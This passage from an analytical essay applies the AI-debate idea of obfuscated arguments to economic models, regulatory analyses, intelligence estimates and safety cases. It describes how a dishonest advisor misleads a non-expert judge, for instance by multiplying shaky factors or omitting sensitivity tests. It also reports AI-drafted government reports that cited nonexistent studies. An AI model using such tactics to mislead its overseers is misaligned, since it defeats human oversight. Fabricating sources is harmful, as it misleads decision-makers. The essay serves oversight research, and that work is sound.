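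Other economists could not reproduce the figure. One of them, a graduate student named Thomas Herndon, became suspicious after failing repeatedly. His teachers at first assumed the mistake was his, because he was a student and Reinhart and Rogoff were eminent. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Herndon asked them for their spreadsheets and received them at the start of April 2013. He and two of his teachers published a critique that month, almost three years after the original paper.

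Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated average growth of 2.2 percent for countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP. They found three faults in Reinhart and Rogoff's earlier calculation. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some of the available data, a spreadsheet formula had skipped several countries, and the average gave each country the same weight however many years it had spent above 90 percent. As a result, one very bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

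The spreadsheet formula is the most famous of the three faults because anyone can see that it is wrong, but it changed the result least, as the New Statesman noted. The weighting mattered much more and was closer to a defensible choice. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their method of averaging. A minister judging a debate about the paper might have overestimated the importance of the formula error because it was the only fault that needed no economics to understand.

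Critics needed the spreadsheet because a printed average gives little information about how it was calculated. If Herndon got a higher average, the difference could have come from his data, the years he left out or how he weighted the countries. For three years, the critics were therefore in much the same position as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

The paper was still not an obfuscated argument. Reinhart and Rogoff believed their conclusion, so it does not fit Barnes and Christiano's definition, and its flaw was too easy to find for the paper to fit the looser one. Reinhart and Rogoff could have found the faulty formula at any time by checking their own file, and an outsider found it within weeks of opening the file.

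### Bad assets that a buyer cannot find

Disclosure solved the Reinhart-Rogoff case, but people can still hide things in a fully disclosed document. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) proved a similar result about collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are financial products whose payments depend on a pool of loans, such as mortgages. The safest portion of a CDO loses money only if many of the loans fail.

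Suppose a seller builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgages and knows that a few of the classes are bad. If the seller distributes the classes at random, each CDO contains only a few bad ones and its safest portion remains fairly safe. A dishonest seller instead concentrates the bad classes in a small number of CDOs. Buyers receive a complete list of each CDO's contents and may even know what share of the mortgages is bad, but they do not know which classes the bad mortgages are in.

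A buyer could look for a group of CDOs that share suspiciously many mortgage classes. If a graph has a dot for each CDO and each class, and a line from each CDO to every class it contains, tampering leaves a small group of dots with more lines between them than chance would produce. If ten of 1,000 classes are bad, the buyer faces about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, far too many to try one by one.

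Computer scientists call finding such a group the densest subgraph problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. Arora and colleagues showed that pricing the CDOs correctly is at least as hard. If no efficient method exists, as is widely believed but unproven, a well-informed buyer with powerful computers could miss the tampering even when the documents are complete.

The seller in this proof knows where the bad assets are, unlike the dishonest debater in an obfuscated argument. An employee who told the buyer which ten classes were bad would end the deception, because the buyer could then count how often those classes appear in each CDO.

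The proof still matters for a ministry whose advisors come from different companies, because the honest advisor may not know what its rival knows. If a modeller knew which of several hundred inputs were too favourable and arranged them to look like ordinary variation, the honest advisor might be unable to find the pattern even with the complete model. Arora and colleagues did not prove this for economic models, though, and a critic of a model, unlike a buyer of CDOs, can change one input at a time and see which ones affect the result.

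### The West Coast Main Line and the Aqua Book

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line, the railway between London and Glasgow. According to the *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, the transport secretary cancelled the competition on 3 October after the department discovered serious technical flaws in the process. Officials had found the flaws while preparing to defend the decision against Virgin in court. The government repaid the four bidders' costs, an estimated £40 million.

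The flaws were in how officials calculated the sum that each bidder had to put at risk and would lose if it abandoned the franchise. They used a spreadsheet called the GDP Resilience Model, which estimated how much the operator's income would fall if the economy did badly. They understated the effects of inflation and passenger growth, and used inconsistent figures for how strongly rail income responds to the economy. The resulting sums were far too small to keep the risk of default at the department's own target.

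Nobody checked the model properly, and the minister had little chance of noticing the error. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) reported that Theresa Villiers, the rail minister, approved the West Coast rail award without knowing how officials had calculated the sum. Some officials also concealed their concerns about the process from senior managers and ministers. A losing bidder, which had a reason to object, prompted the search for the error. The model was a small part of a large bidding process, and officials were able to find what was wrong once they examined it for the court case.

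The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) made eight recommendations and matched the amount of checking to the risk. A simple, low-risk model might need only testing by its developer. A complex model behind a major decision might also need review by outside experts and a full external audit.

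The review led to HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015, revised 2025), a guide to producing reliable analysis for government. It requires verification, which checks that a model does what its designers intended, and validation, which checks that it suits the question. According to *Quality assuring analysis*, these rules apply to anything that turns an input into an output, even a calculation on the back of a napkin.

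Verification is well suited to finding the West Coast errors. A checker who followed each figure through the spreadsheet could have noticed that it treated inflation inconsistently, without needing a view on the future of the railways. The same kind of check would have caught the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's formula. It would not reveal a problem with the tax estimate of 100,000 jobs, because every formula does what the economist intended. Validation might raise the question of which regions to compare, but the reviewers would then be arguing about the same choice as the advisors.

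AI tools may make verification easier without making it complete. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found that AI agents removed almost all the failures in which a program stopped or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and returned a wrong value. Most of the remaining errors were of the second type, as were the errors in the West Coast model.

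### How exposed economic models are

Economic models are most vulnerable to obfuscated arguments when the result is close to the decision threshold, as in the tax case. A minister who only asks whether the tax cut would create any jobs is much safer, since all the estimates, from 21,000 to 100,000, are positive. Similarly, in Gao and Xiao's ten papers, changes that removed an effect's significance usually did not reverse its direction.

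The support for a model's result is often too large for a person to check in full. This matters less than it used to if the advisors have the data and code, because an AI agent can try a few hundred combinations of modelling choices in an afternoon. It cannot do that with a closed model. Even with an open model, an honest advisor may have only a strong doubt about the result, for example when the total implies more new jobs than there are unemployed people to fill them.

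Officials also cannot directly check a model's forecast, because nobody can observe what a tax cut will do five years from now. A non-expert can compare the model's prediction for a past tax cut with what happened, provided its designers did not use that tax cut to build it. The dishonest advisor can still argue that the earlier case was different, and sometimes that will be true.

Closed models with results near a threshold therefore meet all four conditions of exposure whenever the opponent has good evidence that the total is wrong. Opening the files removes many of these cases because most faulty steps can then be found, but an advisor who picks the favourable option at each step still has an advantage. Before approving the tax cut, the minister could ask both advisors to recalculate the estimate with each choice in the table changed. If the results fall on both sides of 80,000, the model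 has not settled the question, even if neither advisor can find a mistake in it.

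## Regulatory impact analyses

A regulatory impact analysis usually takes some of its figures from an economic model and the rest from workplace surveys, medical studies, engineers' quotations and the analysts' own judgement. Opponents have a legal right to challenge these analyses, which they lack for most economic models. Agencies must normally publish the analysis before a rule takes effect.

### The steps of an analysis

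American agencies now follow the restored 2003 version of Circular A-4. For a rule that protects health, the analysis can be summarized in seven steps. The dishonest advisor's case for the solvent limit follows the same steps.

| Step | What the analyst does | The dishonest advisor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Describes what would happen without the rule | 300,000 workers go on breathing 40 parts per million |
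| Exposure | Estimates how far the rule changes that | The average falls to 10 |
| Effect | Converts the change into cases of disease | 3 fewer cases per 10,000 workers a year, or 90 in all |
| Valuation | Puts a dollar value on each case | $10 million a case, or $900 million a year |
| Costs | Adds up what employers and others will pay | $550 million a year |
| Discounting | Reduces the value of effects that come later | No reduction, because the advisor assumes no delay |
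| Sensitivity tests | Repeats the sum with other plausible inputs | Left out |

The choice of discount rate can decide whether a limit's benefits exceed its cost, even when every calculation is correct. A benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as B ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should show results at both 3 and 7 percent. Suppose the disease appears ten years after exposure, so that employers pay from the first year and the benefits begin ten years later. The $900 million then shrinks to about $670 million at 3 percent, which still exceeds the cost, and to about $458 million at 7 percent, which does not.

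An honest analyst would show in the sensitivity tests that using the survey with an average of 25 parts per million cuts the benefit to $450 million. The circular requires a formal uncertainty analysis only for rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year, so a rule like the solvent limit might not need one.

The European Commission's *Better Regulation* guidelines require analysts to define the problem, explain why the European Union should act, state the objectives and set out several options, including doing nothing new. Analysts then estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of each option and compare them. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft, which normally needs its approval to go forward. The comparison may rest on several criteria instead of one net figure, which makes a single wrong number less likely to reverse the recommendation but makes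 it harder for an official to see which number the recommendation depends on.

### Products and sums

The solvent benefit is 300,000 workers × 3 cases per 10,000 × $10 million. If any one of these factors is half the stated figure, the benefit falls to $450 million, which is less than the limit costs.

Now suppose that analysts had studied nine industries separately and found a benefit of $100 million in each, again for a total of $900 million. If three of the estimates turned out to be worthless, $600 million would remain. Four would have to fail entirely before the benefit dropped below $550 million.

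| | Product of three factors | Sum of nine industries |
|---|---|---|
| Stated benefit | $900 million | $900 million |
| What reverses the conclusion | One factor half as large as stated | Four industries with no benefit at all |
| Chance of that, if each part has a 10 percent chance of failing in this way, independently | 27 percent | 0.8 percent |

Researchers who work on prover-estimator debate measure this kind of fragility with a number, rho, which would be much lower for the sum.

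Testing factors one at a time can make an estimate that multiplies them look more reliable than it is. If an analyst lowers any one of the three factors by 20 percent, the benefit falls to $720 million, so the limit passes all three tests. If the analyst lowers all three by 20 percent at once, the benefit falls to $461 million and the limit fails. A dishonest advisor could therefore publish accurate one-at-a-time tests without weakening the case for the limit.

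A total can also hide a shared factor, because all nine industry estimates in it may be multiplied by a figure from the same medical study. An official who sees nine rows in a table would need to ask which figures the rows share.

In large analyses, the net figure is often a small difference between two very large sums. For example, GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency, Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2020), a congressional auditor's summary of a fuel-economy rule, lists an option under which costs would fall by $330.5 billion and benefits by $346.8 billion, for a net loss of $16.3 billion. An error of 5 percent in either total could turn the loss into a gain.

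### The 2018 fuel-economy proposal

In August 2018, two agencies proposed to freeze standards for new cars and light trucks at their 2020 level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel-economy standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits greenhouse gases from the same vehicles. Under President Obama, the agencies had planned to tighten both every year through 2025. Their 2016 review found that the later years of the fuel-economy standards would bring a net benefit of $87.6 billion. The 2018 analysis instead found a net loss of about $176 billion, which made cancelling those years' standards look like a large gain.

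The agencies claimed that the freeze would save more than $500 billion in costs to society and 12,700 lives, as California Air Resources Board's *An Evaluation of NHTSA's Economics-based Modeling* (2018) recounts. It may seem odd that less efficient cars would save lives. NHTSA's reasoning began with a sensible idea, that stricter standards make new cars more expensive and some drivers therefore keep their old ones longer. It put this into its model with two separate sets of equations, one for sales of new cars and one for the scrapping of old cars, and nothing connected the two. In a draft from April 2018, the steps ran as follows:

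1. Stricter standards raise the price of new cars.
2. According to the sales equations, the yearly growth in new-car sales is about 8,000 cars smaller.
3. According to the scrapping equations, the yearly growth in the number of used cars is about 512,000 cars larger.
4. Each car in the model drives a fixed distance for its age, so a larger fleet drives more miles.
5. More miles mean more fatal crashes, which the analysis blames on the stricter standards.

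In the model, drivers kept more than 60 old cars for each new car that went unsold, and stricter standards added about 7 million vehicles to the country's roads by the late 2030s. EPA staff showed how this affected the safety figures. If each extra vehicle is driven 10,000 miles a year and there are ten deaths per billion miles, the analysis counts about 700 deaths a year that the standards would not cause.

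### Who found the problem

EPA staff found the problem before the proposal was public. They received the model in January 2018 and sent their findings to the White House budget office several times, ending with a memo in June. Charmley (2018) forwarded that memo in *Material for today's Light-duty GHG NPRM discussion*. The memo describes how staff started from results that made no economic sense, ran the model with different settings, and finally read its code.

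One of the staff's tests can be understood without any knowledge of car markets. People drive a little more when driving gets cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. The staff set this effect to zero in NHTSA's model. Total miles driven should then have been the same under every standard, but they still rose when the standard was stricter.

The staff fixed total fleet growth at 0.5 percent a year, a rate from a government energy forecast, and used the scrapping equations only to calculate the mix of old and new cars. They also corrected errors in how the model calculated the rebound effect and selected fuel-saving technology. They did not change any input data.

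| | NHTSA's draft model | After EPA's corrections to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect of the proposal | Gain of $49 billion | Loss of $83 billion |
| Effect of the proposal on road deaths | Fewer deaths | 17 more a year |
| Time for buyers to recover the extra cost of the stricter standards | 11.6 years | 3.5 years |

Two of the rebound errors had pushed the results in opposite directions, so each partly hid the other. The staff did not endorse even the corrected model for setting policy, because they thought some of its inputs, such as battery costs, were also wrong.

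The agencies published the proposal two months later with the two sets of equations still unlinked. The government then posted the emails in the public file. According to Lincoln Daily News' *EPA staff disputed claim fuel efficiency plan would save lives*, EPA staff had called the model "indefensible".

Outside economists made the same point using the published results. In *Flawed Analyses of US Auto Fuel Economy Standards* (Science, December 2018), Bento, Gillingham, Jacobsen and colleagues noted that the freeze was supposed to make cars cheaper yet leave the country with 6 million fewer of them in 2029, although people normally buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. With the 6 million cars put back, the freeze's $90.7 billion gain from fewer crashes fell to nearly zero. Scientific American's *Researchers Decry "Misrepresented" Findings in Fuel-Efficiency Rollback Plan* describes Mark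 Jacobsen as a leading scholar on when people scrap old cars.

Their correction still left the freeze with a net benefit, which fell from $176 billion to $64 billion. Part of that reduction came from a second change, counting climate damage worldwide instead of only in the United States. The freeze would become a net loss only if the cost of fuel-saving technology were also at least 26 percent lower than the agencies had estimated. Bento and his colleagues thought that likely, since a cut of that size would still leave the costs at double the 2016 estimate. But engineers can reasonably disagree about the cost of future engines, and an official could not have settled that question by looking at the number of cars.

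### What changed in the final rule

The final rule the agencies issued in March 2020 tightened the standards by 1.5 percent a year instead of freezing them. The Obama plan had called for 5 percent. NHTSA had also revised the model. *Summary of the Trump Administration's fatally flawed U.S. light-duty vehicle efficiency standards* (Isenstadt and Lutsey, 2020), a critical briefing from a clean-transport research group, compares the two analyses of a complete freeze at a 3 percent discount rate.

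| Effect of a freeze, in billions of 2018 dollars | 2018 proposal | 2020 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on vehicle technology | 264 | 148 |
| Saved through fewer crashes and deaths | 207 | 74 |
| Extra spending on fuel | 160 | 216 |
| Net result, counting all other items | Gain of 184 | Loss of 16 |

France, a former EPA division director who opposed the rule, calculated in *Overview of the SAFE Final Rule* (2020) that the final rule's estimate of crash deaths avoided was 79 percent lower than the proposal's. The final analysis dropped more than 840 billion miles of driving that the proposal's scrapping equations had produced.

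The milder final rule had a net cost of $13 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and a net benefit of $16 billion at 7 percent. The agencies wrote that the net benefits "straddle zero" and based their decision on the cost of vehicle technology instead. The opponents had found the flaw and the agencies had largely corrected it, but the rollback still went ahead. A hurried reader could still have seen a much larger number, because American Action Forum's *EPA, DOT Finalize SAFE Vehicles Rule* (2020) put the estimated savings at nearly $200 billion and mentioned that drivers might also lose fuel savings. Under a new president, NHTSA (2022) replaced the standards with ones that rose 8 to 10 percent a year.

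### Buried, not obfuscated

EPA staff found the flaw in the fuel-economy model within five months, so it was hidden rather than obfuscated. A non-expert could then follow the objection, since it is hard to believe that people would keep 60 old cars because one new car went unsold.

It is less clear whether anybody hid the error on purpose. According to Polakovic, Bento said the miscalculations were unlikely to be inadvertent and called them deliberate. The documents show that the government received a warning and published the analysis anyway, which is different from planting an error. An honest modeller adding new equations in a hurry could have produced the same result.

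The opponents had unusual advantages. EPA staff had the code, years of experience with their own model, and official access to the draft. The economists had a published figure for the size of the fleet. If NHTSA had reported only the number of lives saved, outsiders could have said that the figure looked far too high, and NHTSA could have replied that the critics had not found an error. *Appendix A*, a comment from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used the published record to trace 97 to 99 percent of the projected reduction in deaths to assumptions about how much people would drive.

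Before 2018, EPA and NHTSA each published results from their own models. The 2018 proposal relied on NHTSA's model alone, so the public had less access to EPA's model, the best check on the result. EDF (2018) describes how campaign groups asked EPA to release material on its model, got no response, and had to file a formal freedom of information request.

### Comments, central review and courts

American law already lets people outside the agency challenge an impact analysis. The agency must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and answer the significant ones. The fuel-economy proposal drew 792,006 comments. One person spending a minute on each would need more than six years of full-time work to read them all, though many were probably copies of the same letter.

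The comment process works much like a debate in which the critic speaks second, and it suits critics who can identify a specific error. Courts generally refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency in reasonable detail. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can say only that an estimate must be wrong somewhere, so the comment has almost no legal force.

A second opponent is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews major rules before publication. Its staff have seen many impact analyses and know the usual tricks. But they work for the same president as the agency that wrote the rule. In 2018 they received EPA's corrected figures, and the proposal still went out. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires independent agencies, which used to be exempt, to submit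 their rules too.

Critics who lose at both stages can sue. The best-known case about an economic analysis is Business Roundtable v. SEC, which a federal appeals court decided in 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had ordered companies to list certain shareholders' board candidates in the voting papers they send out, expecting this to make companies better run. Business groups argued that the commission had underestimated the costs, including those of contested elections, and they had filed a study that found such contests harmful. The three judges struck down the rule because they found that the commission had counted costs and benefits inconsistently, relied on weak evidence and failed to answer serious objections.

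Like the official in the solvent debate, judges who review an agency's rule usually have no training in economics. The law requires them to decide only whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice, which is easier than deciding whether the rule will do good. This review can expose an agency that ignores a specific objection, but an obfuscated argument could pass because its author can give a plausible answer to every specific objection.

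The same question can count against sound analyses, because a long analysis almost always contains a study the agency discussed too briefly. Critics of the 2011 decision complained that the judges had weighed the competing studies themselves and that any industry able to pay for a contrary study could now threaten a rule. Defenders of the decision answer that the commission's analysis was poor. The commission later hired more economists and in 2012 wrote guidance for its own analyses, which suggests that the defeat did some good. Formal hearings, in which lawyers question the experts in person, are much rarer in rulemaking.

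### Wagner's argument about long records

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that these safeguards make rules unreadable. An agency that expects a lawsuit protects itself by discussing every study and answering every comment at length. A company that may want to sue has to raise every objection in advance, so it submits as much as it can. Neither bears the burden this puts on readers. Groups with little money, which often represent the people a rule would protect, can't keep up, so they drop out, and the agency then hears mainly from those who can. Wagner called this information capture. In *Incomprehensible!* (2019), she and Will Walker found similar incentives in other areas of law, such as consumer contracts.

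If Wagner is right, the law rewards authors for adding support but never for making it easy to check, so a government can produce the conditions for obfuscated arguments without anyone intending to deceive. The fuel-economy rule fits her description. Its final text ran to 1,105 pages, and lawyers on a Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program podcast (2025) put the whole package at almost 2,000.

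One good objection to Wagner's argument is that some rules are long because their subjects are complicated. A short account of how 300 million vehicles age would leave out steps that matter. Another is that detail gives critics something to attack. EPA's staff needed the code and the economists needed the fleet figures, and a 20-page summary would have had neither. But detail helps only when critics have the resources to read it, so this objection limits Wagner's argument without refuting it.

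Shortening the record by order does not solve the problem either. In October 2025 the budget office told agencies they can skip detailed reasoning and public comment when the case for removing a rule is "purely legal", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). That shortens some records by removing the public's chance to challenge the agency's case. Wagner instead wants the law to reward authors whose documents an ordinary reader can follow.

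With AI tools, a company could file a thousand pages of technical objections for a few dollars, and a small campaign group could use AI to read them. The group would still have to find any flaws, and reviewing software misses many planted errors even in short papers.

### Analyses that governments drafted with AI

Governments have begun to use AI systems for this work. ProPublica reported in early 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. A presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. *Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026) quotes the department's top lawyer as saying, "We want good enough." Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* (2026) reports that he expected a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and that the department had already used AI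 to write an aviation rule, not yet published. Another official predicted that people would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", which comes close to an official judging rival advisors.

Nobody outside the department can yet say how good that aviation rule is, but other documents have been published with errors. In May 2025 a White House commission on children's health published a report on the causes of chronic disease, and the news organisation NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. Some references contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in links. The White House described the errors as formatting issues and issued a corrected version.

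Australia's employment department commissioned a report from the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works he knew did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The firm said the report's findings had not changed.

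Unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, these errors were easy to find, because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether an article exists without expertise in welfare law. They are also the errors that readers are most likely to notice, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often AI-drafted analyses contain a badly chosen baseline or a medical study that does not fit. If, as Deloitte claimed, its findings survived the removal of the invented references, either the remaining evidence was enough or the references had never supported anything.

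AI drafting may also reduce errors that are easy to detect without reducing those that are hard to detect. Before publishing an analysis, a department can use software to check that every reference exists. The analysis will then look more reliable, and officials who have learned to distrust analyses with false references will lose that warning sign.

### How exposed impact analyses are

The supporting material for a major rule is nearly always too large for an official to check in full, which meets the second of the four conditions of exposure. Whether the third condition holds depends on how the analysis is structured. One mistake can reverse a benefit that is the product of a few factors, or a net figure close to zero, but a sum of separate estimates can survive several mistakes.

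The first and fourth conditions fail more often for regulatory impact analyses than for a ministry's closed model, because public comment gives critics time and something specific to read. Officials should not rely on public comment when the decisive figure comes from data critics cannot see, such as an employer's own exposure records, or from a judgement that specialists dispute. It also does not help when critics lack money or staff, as Wagner fears.

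The analysis of the solvent limit is vulnerable in all four ways. It multiplies several estimates to get the benefit, the benefit exceeds the cost by only a small margin, the estimates rest on surveys and medical studies that no official can retrace, and the only outside check is a disease registry that may be incomplete. The fuel-economy model was larger and had more errors, but its critics could see how many cars it predicted would be on the road.

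## Security assessments

The economists who criticised the fuel-economy proposal could start from a published figure, the number of cars on the road. Critics of an intelligence estimate seldom have such a figure, because most of the evidence is secret and the state under study is trying to mislead the people collecting it.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose sanctions on a neighbouring country that may be building long-range missiles in a tractor factory. The dishonest advisor argues that it is, citing an informant who works at the factory, satellite photographs of new sheds and a shipment of special steel. The official cannot question the informant, and the honest advisor may not even know who he is. The neighbour can work out when satellites pass overhead and move its lorries indoors. If it learns that the steel attracted attention, it can order the next batch through a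 furniture company, so a sign that was useful last year may no longer be useful now.

An official who receives conflicting security assessments may never find out which one was right. Statisticians publish employment figures after a tax cut, but a country can cancel a missile project without telling anyone. With so few outcomes to check, analysts can't easily learn which kinds of argument tend to fail. New evidence is also scarce, so they often build on earlier judgements, and they may drop the uncertainty attached to them. For example, if last year's assessment concluded that a factory had probably tested a missile engine, this year's analyst may treat the test as fact and estimate how many missiles the factory could make.

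### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies began work by 12 September and printed the estimate on 1 October. Such estimates typically take three to six months, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The drafters took language from existing papers to save time. Analysts at other agencies received the draft two days before the meeting to discuss it, and no outside experts reviewed it. A senior official told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

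In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and was developing small unmanned aircraft, probably to deliver biological agents. A presidential commission's *Case Study* on Iraq later reported that American search teams, working after the 2003 invasion, found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agents and no substantial chemical stockpile. The agencies were right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed, but about little else.

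An estimate can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so the Senate committee's staff tried to judge the reasoning behind the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons without using what search teams later found. About a dozen people worked on this for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. They interviewed more than 200 people and received over 45,000 pages of documents. They concluded that most of the major judgements were either overstated or not supported by the evidence available in 2002. The committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats approved the report unanimously. Members of Congress could not have repeated this work before voting on the war, because they voted about ten days after the agencies printed the estimate.

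### Layering

The committee used the word "layering" for building an assessment mainly on previous judgements, without much new evidence. It called this a legitimate and often useful method, provided that the uncertainty of the earlier judgements carries through to the new one. In the chemical weapons part of the estimate it did not:

1. Analysts saw a particular tanker truck, whose presence they considered a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
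2. Largely because of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely because of that, they judged that Iraq had started producing chemical agents again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it in the past year.

Readers of the estimate saw the conclusion about production and a figure in tons, but could not tell how much depended on what a truck was carrying. If each of the three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If the truck was carrying something else, Iraq might still have been making chemical weapons, but the analysts would have needed other evidence to show it.

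A layered argument forms an argument tree with many levels but few branches, so an opponent with access to the underlying reports could have led a judge to the truck in two steps. Without that access, the opponent could only have said that the evidence seemed thin.

The section on biological weapons had the same structure. The agencies judged that every main element of Iraq's programme was active, mostly because they believed Iraq had laboratories mounted on vehicles. Nearly all the information about the vehicles came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up and whom American intelligence officers could not question directly. Some officials had doubts about him, but most biological weapons analysts outside the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) never saw the reports that raised them. More doubts emerged before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against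 Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody passed them on to him.

The presidential commission found that repeated short reports on a subject in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. Agencies also kept using another informant's reports, including in the 2002 estimate, after officials had identified him as a fabricator. The agencies had no general requirement to recall such reports.

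### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for use in a bomb, and called the purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department disagreed. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that both believed the tubes were for ordinary rockets and that officials played down their dissent before the war.

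The dissenters had found the weak step in the argument. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. An official who knew nothing about centrifuges could have compared the two specifications. The match did not rule out centrifuges, but the case for them was weak, consisting mainly of the claims that the tubes could be used that way and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. After the war, the search teams concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

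Analysts had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001. George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence agencies collectively, told the committee that he did not learn of the disagreement until the estimate was being drafted in September 2002. CIA analysts wrote the president's daily briefing, and the CIA briefers who presented it did not have to explain other agencies' views. The CIA also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department, whose analysts were the government's nuclear experts. One CIA analyst explained that the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

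United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and those who examined the tubes found that the evidence fitted the rocket explanation. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. Analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and took a lack of evidence elsewhere as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. The presidential commission described this as a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

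An official who believes that an adversary is good at concealment will learn less from an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a weapons programme exists, and that an inspection would uncover an existing programme half the time. If inspectors find nothing, the chance should fall to about 67 percent, and to 50 percent if a second, independent inspection also finds nothing. If the official instead thinks concealment is so good that inspectors would succeed only one time in 20, the first empty inspection lowers the chance only to 79 percent. A dishonest advisor can therefore protect its conclusion by exaggerating the adversary's skill at concealment. An official can make this harder by asking both advisors to estimate the inspectors' chance of success before the inspection begins.

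The analysts had some reason to fear concealment. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They learned after the war that it had been much closer. The commission faulted them for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons become a presumption, but not for the suspicion itself. Neither investigation found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

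Politicians conveyed even less of the uncertainty when they described the prewar Iraq estimate in public. In 2008, when the Senate Intelligence Committee published its later findings, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence as fact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

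### Was the Iraq estimate an obfuscated argument?

Two agencies knew which step in the argument about the tubes was wrong and could say why, so the argument was not obfuscated. Their objection did not change the estimate's main nuclear judgement because the agencies that disagreed with them controlled the testing and the briefings. The estimate also cited other purchases, so a reader who accepted the rocket explanation could still have believed in a nuclear programme. OnTheIssues, a website that collects politicians' statements, reproduces the Senate committee's later conclusion that the State Department's bureau had been right to find no compelling case for such a programme.

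Curveball's story was harder to challenge because nobody would let analysts outside the CIA check it. To an opponent, a flaw in a claim that can't be checked is much like an obfuscated argument, although here the difficulty would have disappeared if the people who doubted the story had shared their doubts.

The Senate committee found no sign that analysts had questioned the assumption that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. The agencies had procedures for challenging it, such as red teams, which are groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view, but did not use them. This case does not fit Barnes and Christiano's definition of an obfuscated argument, which requires both sides to know that the conclusion is wrong, because most of the agencies believed the conclusion. Opposing advisors would have helped even if they had only asked what the tanker truck was for.

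### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. As with intelligence estimates, defence officials approve and rely on these long analyses although they could not have written them. No foreign government is trying to deceive the people who write a safety case, so a flawed one shows how an analysis can go wrong without secrecy or an adversary.

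On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

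The ministry already had a safety case for the Nimrod. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, producing it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts, a team at the defence ministry wrote the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent advisor, according to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

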